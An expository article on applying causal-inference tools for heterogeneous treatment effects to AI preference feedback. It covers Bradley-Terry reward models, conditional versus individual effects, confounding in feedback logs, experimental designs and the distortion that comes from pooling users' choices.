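# Estimating how the value of an AI response differs between users: causal forests, meta-learners and their limits

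## How a response's value can differ between users

Preference feedback records how people judge an AI system's responses, through ratings, thumbs up or down, or choices between two responses to the same prompt. Companies use it to train the large language models behind chat assistants, usually by combining everyone's judgments into one measure of how good a response is. But people disagree about how long or how technical an answer should be. Statisticians in medicine and economics have tools for studying a similar problem, called heterogeneous treatment effects, where a drug or policy helps some people and harms others. Applied to preference feedback, these tools might show how much a response, or a feature of it such as its length, is worth to different kinds of users and perhaps to a single user.

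### From feedback to a reward model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) outlines the standard method of that name in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect preference feedback and use it to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts with a single number how good people would find a response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

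OpenAI built InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3 using human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, asked them to rank alternative outputs for the same prompt, and trained a reward model on a dataset of about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the outputs about as much, but the team left open how the models would perform for broader groups, or on prompts where people disagree.

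Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says it largely contributes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Users can reasonably differ on these qualities, though not on whether a proof is correct. For example, the same explanation can be too long for one reader and too short for another.

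Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers response A to response B then depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts a reward gap of 0 into a 50% probability, a gap of 1 into about 73% and a gap of 2 into about 88%. Training fits the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of $\log(1+e^{-g})$ over all comparisons, where $g$ is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. A comparison adds a lot to this sum if the rejected response gets a much higher reward than the chosen one, and almost nothing if it gets a much lower one. Because the formula depends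 only on gaps, choices reveal differences between rewards but not their absolute level, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*.

### What one shared reward leaves out

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the response, but not on the person. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) spell out the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that a disagreement between them is noise around a shared judgment. If 100 people compare two answers and split 50 to 50, the fitted reward gap is zero, whether all 100 were indifferent and picked at random or 50 badly wanted one answer and 50 badly wanted the other. The next stage of training can magnify the reward model's errors, because when developers optimize hard, even a small reward gap between two responses shifts a large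 amount of probability from one to the other.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives each type of user its own reward function. In one of its examples, a long summary is worth 4 to one type and a short summary 0, while for another type these values are reversed. The paper proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such types, so pooling users' choices can distort even the estimate of their average reward.

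Pluralistic alignment is the effort to train or steer AI systems to serve people whose values and tastes differ, and not only an average person. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish between aims such as covering the range of views on a contested question (Overton pluralism), answering faithfully from a given perspective (steerable pluralism), and reproducing how often each answer occurs in a population (distributional pluralism). They argue that a developer pursuing any of these aims must also say whose preferences define success. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities. The model's overall rate for option A is 50%, the same as the population's, but its rate for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

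Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization, or fitting responses to one user, as a related but separate goal, because accurately predicting one person's taste does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. They also warn against dividing users too finely, since an estimate by age, gender and religion together may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate by gender alone. For either goal, a developer still needs to know how much difference a response makes for a specified group or person.

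### Potential outcomes

EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a methods guide for researchers, introduces treatment effects with the example of a woman who takes an aspirin. She has a mild headache, but would have had a bad one without the aspirin. The effect of the aspirin on her is the difference between the two headaches, only one of which happens. Statisticians call the aspirin the treatment and the two headaches her potential outcomes.

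With an AI assistant, the treatment is the response or some feature of it, and the outcome is the user's evaluation. If a user asks why a medicine makes her dizzy, the assistant can give a detailed answer or a short one. $Y(1)$ is the rating she would give the detailed answer, and $Y(0)$ is the rating she would give the short one. The effect of detail on her rating is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Normally she reads only one answer and may not rate it, so we observe at most one of the two ratings.

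Collecting ratings from more users does not by itself reveal how a response affects each user. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, note that without strong extra assumptions the same data can come from populations with different individual effects. Suppose half of the users who get a detailed answer rate it 40 and half rate it 60, and the users who get a short answer split the same way. Each user might give both kinds of answer the same rating, so that detail has no effect on anyone. Or the users who would rate the detailed answer 60 might rate the short one 40, while those who would rate the detailed answer 40 might rate the short one 60. Detail would then be worth +20 to half the users and −20 to the rest. One rating per user cannot distinguish these two populations, however many users there are,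 but it does reveal the average effect, which is zero in both.

A side-by-side comparison shows the user both answers, but her choice gives only partial information about how much she values each. She judges the answers together, so her judgment may differ from the rating she would give either one alone. Her choice also shows which answer she preferred, but not by how much. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the pair of responses together as the treatment, and the choice as the outcome. Each person then has a potential choice for every pair she might have seen, but feedback records only her choices for the pairs she did see.

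### From the average down to a single occasion

Users return with new questions and in different moods. Let $i$ stand for a user, $t$ for an occasion when that user asks something, and $X_i$ for what the developer knows about the user. We can then define four effects, each narrower than the one before it.

| Effect | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | $\tau = E[Y_{it}(1)-Y_{it}(0)]$ | The mean difference over all users and occasions |
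| Conditional average effect (CATE) | $\tau(x) = E[Y_{it}(1)-Y_{it}(0) \mid X_i = x]$ | The mean difference among users with observed characteristics $x$ |
| Individual effect | $\tau_i = E_t[Y_{it}(1)-Y_{it}(0)]$, with user $i$ fixed | The mean difference over one user's occasions |
| Effect on a single occasion | $\tau_{it} = Y_{it}(1)-Y_{it}(0)$ | The difference for one user, once |

Much of the literature writes the individual effect as $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$, without distinguishing the effect on one occasion from the effect for a person across occasions. Researchers who study one person at a time need this distinction. *Person as Population* separates the effect at one measurement from the average effect over a person's periods. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (2024), on experiments with a single patient, separates the effect at one time from the expected effect for that person.

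Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, show in a linear model what each step down the ladder adds. Their units are schools trying out a new curriculum; with users in place of schools, the effect on one occasion is

$$\tau_{it} = \tau + a\,x_i + b\,v_{it} + w_{it}$$

Here $x_i$ is an observed characteristic and $w_{it}$ is random noise with mean zero. The term $v_{it}$ is an unrecorded circumstance that varies around the user's typical level, $u_i$. Averaging over a user's occasions removes $w_{it}$ and replaces $v_{it}$ with $u_i$, which leaves the individual effect, $\tau + a x_i + b u_i$. Averaging over all users with the same $x_i$ also removes $u_i$, since its mean is zero, and leaves the CATE, $\tau + a x_i$. The average over everyone is $\tau$.

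One simulation by Bynum and colleagues sets $\tau=0$, $a=1$ and $b=-2$. A unit with $x_i=1$ and $u_i=1$ then has a CATE of +1 and an individual effect of −1. They also fitted nonlinear models to data on New York City high schools and simulated experiments on them. For a high percentage of schools, the CATE, the school's own average effect and its effect in a single run did not all have the same sign. The experiments assigned treatment at random, so bias in which schools received it cannot explain the disagreement.

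### A running example

In an invented population, users rate answers from 0 to 100, and the treatment is a detailed answer instead of a short one. The detailed answer raises ratings by an average of 12 points among experts, who make up 40% of users, and lowers them by an average of 8 points among novices, who make up the other 60%. Within each group, individual effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. When one user rates the same kind of answer repeatedly, the ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points.

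The split is adapted from an example by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, in which medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. In real logs, expertise would then be a confounder, because it would influence both which responses a user sees and how the user evaluates them. For now, we assume that users are shown answers at random. This also guarantees overlap, which means that every kind of user has a real chance of seeing each kind of answer.

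The average effect is zero:

$$0.4 \times 12 + 0.6 \times (-8) = 4.8 - 4.8 = 0$$

A developer who tested detailed answers on everyone would find no change in the mean rating and might conclude that detail does not matter. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a drug cures 70% of patients but makes the symptoms of the other 30% much worse. The paper considers it unclear whether a regulator should approve the drug, even though its average effect is positive.

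Expertise recovers a good part of what the average hides. The variance of individual effects is the variance between the groups plus the variance within them:

$$\underbrace{0.4 \times 12^2 + 0.6 \times (-8)^2}_{96} + \underbrace{10^2}_{100} = 196$$

Individual effects therefore have a standard deviation of 14 points, and expertise explains 49% of their variance (96 of 196). The two CATEs, +12 for experts and −8 for novices, have no estimation error here. Still, about 12% of experts are better off with the short answer, because their own effects lie more than 1.2 within-group standard deviations below the group mean. About 21% of novices are better off with the detailed answer. Even if every user is classified correctly, choosing answers by group gives 17% of all users the answer they like less.

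Künzel and colleagues split the expected squared error in predicting one person's effect into two parts, the spread of true effects around the CATE and the error in estimating the CATE. Better estimation reduces only the second part. In the example, the first part is 100, so even a perfect estimate of the CATE misses a typical user's effect by about 10 points, compared with 14 for a prediction based only on the overall average. The CATE is still the best guess available from expertise alone.

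Observed characteristics can also explain none of the variation in a treatment's effect. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, builds a linear case in which an observed and an unobserved characteristic both change the effect. At one value of the correlation between them, the CATE is +1 for everybody, so an analyst would see no heterogeneity, even though the treatment harms roughly 36% of individuals. Vegetabile adds that a population has a separate CATE for each set of characteristics an analyst conditions on, and two of them can show opposite patterns in the same experiment. If the developer had recorded users' native language instead of their expertise, the group effects in the example would be different but still correct.

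The effect for one person can also vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose an expert's individual effect is exactly 12 points, and her ratings of the two kinds of answer vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 20. The difference on one occasion then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2+20^2}$, about 28 points, and she prefers the short answer about a third of the time. The difference varies less if some of the variation is shared, as when a bad day lowers both ratings equally. Some of the variation may also be rating error, such as a careless click, rather than a change in what the answer was worth to her. Bynum and colleagues stress that data from one experiment do not separate these sources, so an analyst has to assume which are present. In real ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that people differ stably in how much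 they reward length, and that for most features of a response the weight varies at least as much between conversations as between people.

One rating from each of many users can be enough to estimate the average effect and the CATE. Estimating the individual effect requires the same person to rate both kinds of answer, and with only one rating of each, the noise of 28 points is much larger than the 10-point spread that expertise leaves unexplained. How close an analyst can get to the individual effect therefore depends on the feedback that companies and researchers actually collect.

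## Designing or checking the feedback data

To estimate the value of a detailed answer, researchers have to define what counts as the treatment. It can be one particular response, a single feature changed while the rest of the text stays the same, or a feature and whatever the system tends to produce with it. This choice can change the size of the effect and even its sign.

### Choosing the treatment

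Whole responses are the simplest treatments, because the analyst does not have to decide in advance which features matter. But a language model rarely writes the same text twice, so most responses have only one reader, and findings about one response do not carry over to the next. Whole responses work better as treatments when many people judge the same texts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which includes 2,582 prompts with at least 10 annotators each, so an analyst can see directly how people's opinions of identical answers differ.

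Developers usually care about a feature that they can ask for again, such as detail. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, split each text into the feature of interest and the rest of its language, $S$. The isolated effect of the feature keeps the rest of the language the same on both sides of the comparison. The natural effect lets it vary as it does in practice:

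$$\text{isolated: } E[Y(1,S)-Y(0,S)] \qquad\quad \text{natural: } E[Y(1,S_1)]-E[Y(0,S_0)]$$

Here $S_1$ is the language that usually accompanies the feature, and $S_0$ is the language of texts without it.

The gap between the two effects can be large. Suppose that in the running example 90% of detailed answers contain technical jargon, against 30% of short ones. Jargon adds 10 points to an expert's rating and takes 15 points off a novice's. The effects of +12 and −8 could then break down like this:

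$$\text{experts: } 6 + 0.6 \times 10 = 12 \qquad\quad \text{novices: } 1 + 0.6 \times (-15) = -8$$

Novices dislike the detailed answers this system writes, but they would slightly prefer detailed answers to short ones if the detailed ones contained no more jargon.

Which effect matters depends on what the developer can change. If they can only add "be more detailed" to the system's instructions, the responses will also contain more jargon, so the natural effect is the relevant one. They need the isolated effect if they can control jargon separately, but that effect is sometimes hard to interpret. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so it is unclear what the effect of optimism without positive emotion would mean.

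The isolated effect is also harder to estimate from ordinary text, because the analyst has to describe the rest of the language well enough to hold it fixed. Lin and colleagues found a trade-off in how detailed that description should be. A rich description, such as an embedding (the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text), predicts readers' reactions well, but it can also nearly reveal whether the feature is present, which leaves few comparable texts with and without it. A thin description keeps more texts comparable but omits things that affect readers, so the estimate includes their effects. Lin and colleagues also bound the resulting bias, so an analyst can work out how much the description would have to miss before the estimated effect could change sign.

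### Ratings, choices and what to randomize

When a user rates only one of two responses, the analyst has to fill in her missing rating of the other with ratings from other users or other occasions. This substitution is fair only if the system picks at random which response to show for a given prompt.

A side-by-side choice needs no substitute, because the same user has read both answers. Her mood and her generosity as a rater affect both sides and cancel out, so the label is already a contrast, though a noisy one. The developer should still randomize the positions of the two responses, since users may tend to favor the one on the left, a possibility that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar allow for in their model. If experts mostly compare two detailed answers and novices mostly compare two short ones, the developer can learn little from their choices about how either group values detail.

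Uninformative pairs are common. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that default sampling gives responses to one prompt that are so alike that alignment methods struggle to learn common human preferences from them. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore used negatively correlated sampling, which makes the candidates less similar, and found that this makes diverse preferences easier to learn.

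Another problem is careless labels. ChatGPT has a comparison mode that occasionally shows a user two responses to her own query and asks which she prefers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that users can judge answers to their own questions better than hired annotators can, but have no incentive to choose carefully. In their model, if a share $p$ of the population prefers response A, user $j$ picks A with probability

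$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where the attentiveness $\eta_j$ runs from 0 for someone who flips a coin to 1 for someone who always chooses with care.

Attentiveness is hard to distinguish from taste. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive, with $p=0.6$, or could have an attentiveness of only 0.2, with $p=1$. Cai and Li therefore draw the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and infer that users who favor the stronger model more often are more attentive. Their main analysis assumes that the stronger model's average win rate is the same for all users, although they suggest grouping users where this fails. This assumption is risky for research on differences between users, because a user who carefully and consistently prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive, and the filter would discard her feedback.

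### Confounding and overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions under which recorded choices reveal what users would choose. Let $T$ be the prompt and two responses a user sees, and $L$ her recorded choice. Let $L(t)$ be the choice she would make if she saw the texts $t$, and $C$ be relevant facts about her, such as her expertise.

- **Consistency**, $L = L(T)$: the recorded choice is the one she would make on seeing those texts.
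- **Unconfoundedness**, $L(t) \perp T \mid C$: among users with the same $C$, those who see particular texts do not differ systematically in their preferences from those who see others.
- **Overlap**, $0 < P(T=t \mid C=c) < 1$: every kind of user has some chance of seeing every combination of texts.

Together these conditions give

$$E[L(t) \mid C=c] = E[L \mid T=t,\, C=c]$$

The left side is the average potential choice among users of one kind, which the analyst wants to know. The right side is an average the analyst can compute from the data. If $C$ affects users' preferences but not the texts they see, the analyst can leave it out and still estimate the average over all users correctly.

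Feedback from ordinary use often violates unconfoundedness, because the people who judge the responses also wrote the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical experts, for instance, get the jargon they like because of the questions they ask. The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose experts receive the detailed answer 80% of the time and novices only 20% of the time, and that both groups would give the short answer the same average rating. Experts then make up 73% of the readers of detailed answers, so detailed answers appear to raise ratings by

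$$0.73 \times 12 + 0.27 \times (-8) \approx 6.5 \text{ points}$$

The true average effect is zero. An analyst who knows which users are experts can recover +12 and −8 by comparing ratings within each group. Without that information, the analyst cannot correct the error from the ratings.

Assigning prompts at random would remove the link between users' expertise and the texts they judge, but people would then judge answers to questions they might never ask. Alternatively, users can keep their own prompts while the system randomizes the responses. The analyst then learns how much experts value detail in answers to experts' questions and how much novices value it in answers to novices' questions. Any difference could come from the questions as well as from people's tastes.

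### Overlap in features instead of texts

Overlap cannot hold literally for language, because there are far too many possible texts and often at most one user judges any given pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of latent features determines the reward. These features describe the prompt (such as its topic or type of task) and the response (such as its length, style or factual correctness).

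If the features capture everything that affects the reward, a reward model can predict how users will judge a new text from their judgments of older texts with the same features. Every kind of user then needs a chance of seeing every combination of features, but not every text. With two topics, two lengths, and jargon either present or absent, there are eight kinds of prompt and response to cover.

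Prompt features belong on the list because they change what makes a response good. Conciseness, for example, is usually more valuable in a summary than in creative writing.

An analyst using this approach rarely knows the full list of features, and a model that learns them from data may pick up length or formatting instead of what users value. Features also tend to be correlated. Complete answers are seldom succinct, for example, so it is hard to estimate the value of each quality separately.

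Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much such correlations harm reward models, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. They generated artificial preferences with a fixed rule that set the reward to one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. The training data included the texts and the choices but not the scores. In each test pair, one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

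| Correlation in training | Accuracy on pairs like the training data | Accuracy on trade-off pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A test set that resembled the training data would have hidden most of the problem. The problem arises because only trade-off pairs show how much one feature counts against the other, and these pairs become rarer as the correlation grows. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, trade-off pairs make up 50% of the data at a correlation of 0, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. More data would eventually solve the problem, because trade-off pairs never disappear completely. However, the artificial preferences all followed one rule, so the experiment included no differences between users.

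### When users' goals shape their prompts

Their other experiment did include such differences. It used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons with one part about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts are quite different. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, giving each pair of responses a verdict for both goals. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to simulate two kinds of users, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They varied how often a user's goal matched the type of prompt, from 50%, which means no confounding, to 100%, as in the original data.

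They trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons each and gave each one the user's goal. The base model takes the goal as an additional input. The multihead model computes a shared description of the text, then feeds it to a separate predictor for each goal. The adversarial model adds another network, trained to predict the user's goal from the shared description. Training favors descriptions that predict preferences and penalizes those that make the goal easy to predict. This reduces the information they contain about the type of prompt, which correlates with the goal but does not cause the preference.

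The table shows accuracy on mismatched examples, such as when a user who cares about helpfulness judges responses to a prompt from the harmlessness part. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Goal matches prompt type in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

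The adversarial model helped most when confounding was strong but incomplete. At 90% confounding, the training data still contained about 3,000 mismatched examples, and the model beat the base model by 3 percentage points. At 100% there were no mismatched examples, all three models stayed below 55% accuracy, and the adversarial model did slightly worse than the others. Its accuracy on matched examples was still 68.4%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. A better architecture can make better use of limited overlap, but only if some overlap exists. Even a small share of unusual combinations of users and prompts is therefore worth collecting deliberately.

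The adversarial model also needs data on each user's goal, which real logs rarely contain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their goals from demographics and past interactions. Both approaches depend on guessing the confounders correctly.

### Logging the unseen response

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes a method that does not require identifying the confounders. It relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so the same user could have received a different answer to the same prompt. In the simplest case, with two candidate responses and a rating, the method works as follows.

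1. For each prompt, the system has two candidate responses, and chance decides which one the user sees.
2. The developer logs the user's rating, the features of both responses, and the ratio $k$ of two probabilities: the chance that the system would have shown the unseen response, divided by the chance that it would show the one the user saw.
3. The analyst keeps only mixed pairs, in which one response is detailed and the other short.
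4. The analyst compares the ratings of users who saw the detailed response with those of users who saw the short one, and gives more weight to responses that were unlikely to appear.

With $n$ mixed pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\,(1+k_i)\,Y_i$$

where $D_i$ is +1 if user $i$ saw the detailed response and −1 if she saw the short one. The weight $1+k_i$ is one divided by the chance that the system would pick the response she saw from its pair. A response with a 25% chance has $k=3$ and a weight of 4, which makes up for the three times out of four that the user would have seen the other one. If both responses always have an even chance, the method amounts to comparing the mean ratings of the two groups.

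The developer does not need to know which users are experts. Expertise can influence the two candidates, but given the pair and its recorded probabilities, chance alone determines which one the user sees. With even chances, users who saw the detailed response in a mixed pair are therefore comparable to those who saw the short one, even in unmeasured ways. In the confounded log above, suppose each candidate has an 80% chance of being detailed for an expert and a 20% chance for a novice. Both groups then get a mixed pair 32% of the time, and the estimate is the true average effect of zero rather than 6.5.

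Pairs in which both responses are detailed or both are short contain no contrast, and keeping them would pull the estimate towards zero. But dropping them changes whose effect the analyst measures. If each candidate response for an expert had a 90% chance of being detailed, only 18% of experts' pairs would have one detailed and one short response, and the estimate would be about −2.5. That is correct for cases where the system could have produced either kind of response, but it is not the average over all users.

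The ratio has to describe how the system chose within the pair. If both responses are independent draws from the same language model and the user sees the first one, the correct ratio is 1, because either order was equally likely however improbable the wording. Athey and colleagues suggest that an analyst could request two responses from a language model and compute the ratio from the probabilities the model assigned to each text, but for independent draws this gives the wrong ratio unless those probabilities are equal. The ratio can differ from 1 when, for example, a system favors one item on a fixed shortlist.

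Some logs contain only the response that the user saw. The analyst may be able to rerun the model on the stored prompt and context to estimate how often it gives a detailed answer. One way is to rerun it until the kind of answer the user saw has come up $r$ times. If this takes $T$ runs, $T/r$ is an unbiased estimate of the weight for that user's rating. Athey and colleagues recommend an $r$ of five to ten. If a prompt leads to a detailed answer 20% of the time, getting five detailed answers takes 25 runs on average. The reruns must use the same model version and settings as the original. To check this, the analyst can take the prompts that led to detailed answers in 30% of reruns and see whether about 30% of the users received a detailed answer.

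The method estimates a bundled effect, which Athey and colleagues call the conditional treatment-averaged causal effect. This is the average effect of receiving detailed answers as the system writes them, including their jargon. In the running example, the method estimates +12 for experts and −8 for novices, rather than the isolated effects of +6 and +1. To hold jargon fixed, the analyst would have to use only pairs that differ in detail but have the same amount of jargon, and a system that always varies the two together produces no such pairs.

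Athey and colleagues prove that the method extends from averages to differences between users with different recorded characteristics. The analyst makes the same comparison within each group, or feeds the mixed pairs to the estimators for the CATE. But a difference between groups may not come from their tastes. Suppose everyone gains 10 points when an answer grows from 100 to 200 words, but only 2 points when it grows from 400 to 500. If the system offers novices the shorter pair and experts the longer one, novices will seem to value length more. To avoid this, Athey and colleagues propose comparing groups only among pairs with the same average level of the feature. Estimating a single user's effect would take many mixed pairs from her alone, because each pair is an experiment with one participant.

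Analysts can also use the unseen response to test for confounding in ordinary analyses. A response the user never saw cannot affect her rating. If its features still predict the rating after the analyst controls for the features of the response she did see, the system has been matching responses to users, and a simple comparison of ratings is unreliable.

### Randomizing several features at once

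A developer who can run an experiment can more directly separate features that usually occur together by using a conjoint design. The researcher describes each option by several features, sets each one at random, and asks people to rate the options or choose between them. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), marketers use such designs to estimate willingness to pay, health economists to study patients' treatment preferences, and political scientists to study attitudes to immigrants and candidates. Researchers have also used them to study which interfaces people prefer for generative AI systems.

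For an AI assistant, the features might be detail, jargon, worked examples and a friendly tone. If each is either present or absent, there are 16 versions of an answer. Suppose 160 users each rate one version. Half see a detailed answer and half a short one, so the estimate for detail compares 80 ratings with 80. The same ratings give an 80-to-80 comparison for each of the other features. Splitting the 160 ratings across four separate experiments would allow only a 20-to-20 comparison in each. Because the design varies detail and jargon independently, it would show that novices in the running example slightly like detail when jargon is held fixed. If the same person rates many versions, a conjoint design can also support estimates for that person alone.

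Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt the usual summary of such designs, the average marginal component effect, to choices between two responses. Their version is the probability that a user prefers a response with the feature to one without it when the two are otherwise the same, averaged over the possible combinations of other features. The analyst decides how to weight these combinations, for example equally or by how often they occur in real use. This choice can change the result if the value of detail depends on the topic.

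Athey and colleagues point out two drawbacks of randomizing many features. Estimating how features interact requires a large sample, and in the example each of the 16 versions has only 10 ratings. Some combinations also make little sense, so real users who see them have a worse experience. With text, somebody, or more likely a language model, also has to write all the versions. Asking for jargon may also make the answer longer, so the developer should measure the features of the finished texts rather than rely on the instructions.

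### Checking an existing dataset

Many analysts have to work with feedback that somebody else collected. Four questions help establish what it can show. The table applies them to PRISM, a public dataset built from 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

| Question | Why it matters | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts? | People who ask different questions may also have different tastes | Participants wrote their own, and the topics varied somewhat with their identity |
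| How did the system assign responses? | Without randomization or logged probabilities, the analyst has to assume that no confounder is missing | Up to four models answered each opening prompt, but nobody randomized the features of the answers |
| Can an analyst follow users over time? | Individual effects require repeated judgments by the same person | Yes, through pseudonymous IDs linked to a survey |
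| How many judgments did each user give? | A few noisy judgments say little about one person | A median of six conversations, usually with about four rated responses to the opening prompt |

PRISM's main strength is that each participant rated several answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. Comparing ratings within a conversation therefore holds both the person and the question fixed. Chen and colleagues made this comparison, and also adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. In the opening turn, answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher.

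That figure still does not isolate the effect of length, because longer answers can differ in other ways that the researchers did not measure. In later turns, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the figure was only 1.8 points. Part of the gap may come from qualities that vary between models along with length, although the later turns also differed in other respects. Kirk and colleagues continued each conversation with the model the participant had rated highest, so participants' tastes influenced which answers they saw later. This is a problem when comparing later turns between participants, but not when comparing the two answers within a turn.

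PRISM also has limited overlap in response length, because Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to keep length from influencing preferences. Analysts therefore cannot use PRISM to estimate how much anyone would value a 500-word explanation, whatever method they choose.

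## Turning choices into a measure of value

PRISM's participants rated each answer, but most preference data consist of choices between two responses, which don't show how strongly each user felt. Even with choices from many users, the size of the majority doesn't measure the size of the average effect, and the majority can prefer the response with the lower average value.

### When the more popular response is worth less

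Suppose that 70% of users prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, while 30% prefer B by 3 units. Utility here is the value that the Bradley–Terry model calls a reward, and each user chooses according to that model. A then wins most of the choices:

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 \approx 52.6\%$$

B nevertheless has the higher average utility, because A's average advantage is negative:

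$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.2$$

The two results disagree because the logistic function flattens out as the gap grows. Tripling the gap from 1 to 3 raises the chance of choosing the preferred response only from 73% to 95%, so the minority's stronger preference has little extra effect on the choices. A pooled Bradley–Terry model, which fits one reward gap to everyone's choices, puts A ahead by 0.10. Even if the minority's preference grew without limit, users would still choose A 51% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a general version of this example.

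Averaging utilities across users assumes that one unit of utility means the same for every user. Choices alone cannot confirm this, but most of the work below assumes it.

Noise in users' choices makes the problem smaller. Suppose users in the running example pick the detailed answer whenever they would rate it higher on that occasion. With the rating noise assumed in that example, experts pick it 66% of the time and novices 39%. The overall share is 49.9%, almost exactly the 50% that an average effect of zero implies. Without noise, it would be 48.1%. Noise keeps most users near the middle of the curve, where choice rates rise almost in proportion to value.

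### Borda counts and distortion

With more than two responses, a pooled model ranks them by their Borda count, the chance that a response beats an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two types of user and three responses, raising the third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

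Borda counts can also favor a response that nobody likes much. In the same paper, the earlier example has a third type of user, alongside the two who disagree about long and short summaries. This type values only medium summaries, which are worth 1 to everyone. The medium summary ranks first by Borda count, although its average value is 1 and the long and short summaries each average 1.33. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking.

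Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, so a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

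$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many users take part. The bound is 1.08 at $\beta=1$, 2.5 at $\beta=5$ and 5.0 at $\beta=10$.

The proof uses a population whose choices split 50 to 50 between every pair of responses. For instance, at $\beta=5$, suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others, but it cannot be identified from the comparisons.

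Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to standard training, achieves this bound. It looks for a random mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head choices. Standard training can do about twice as badly when $\beta$ is large, and exponentially badly once developers also limit how far the model may move from its starting point. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting the same pooled model to users' choices, so Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked language model may not serve users best on average. These results describe worst cases, and the loss in a typical population may be much smaller.

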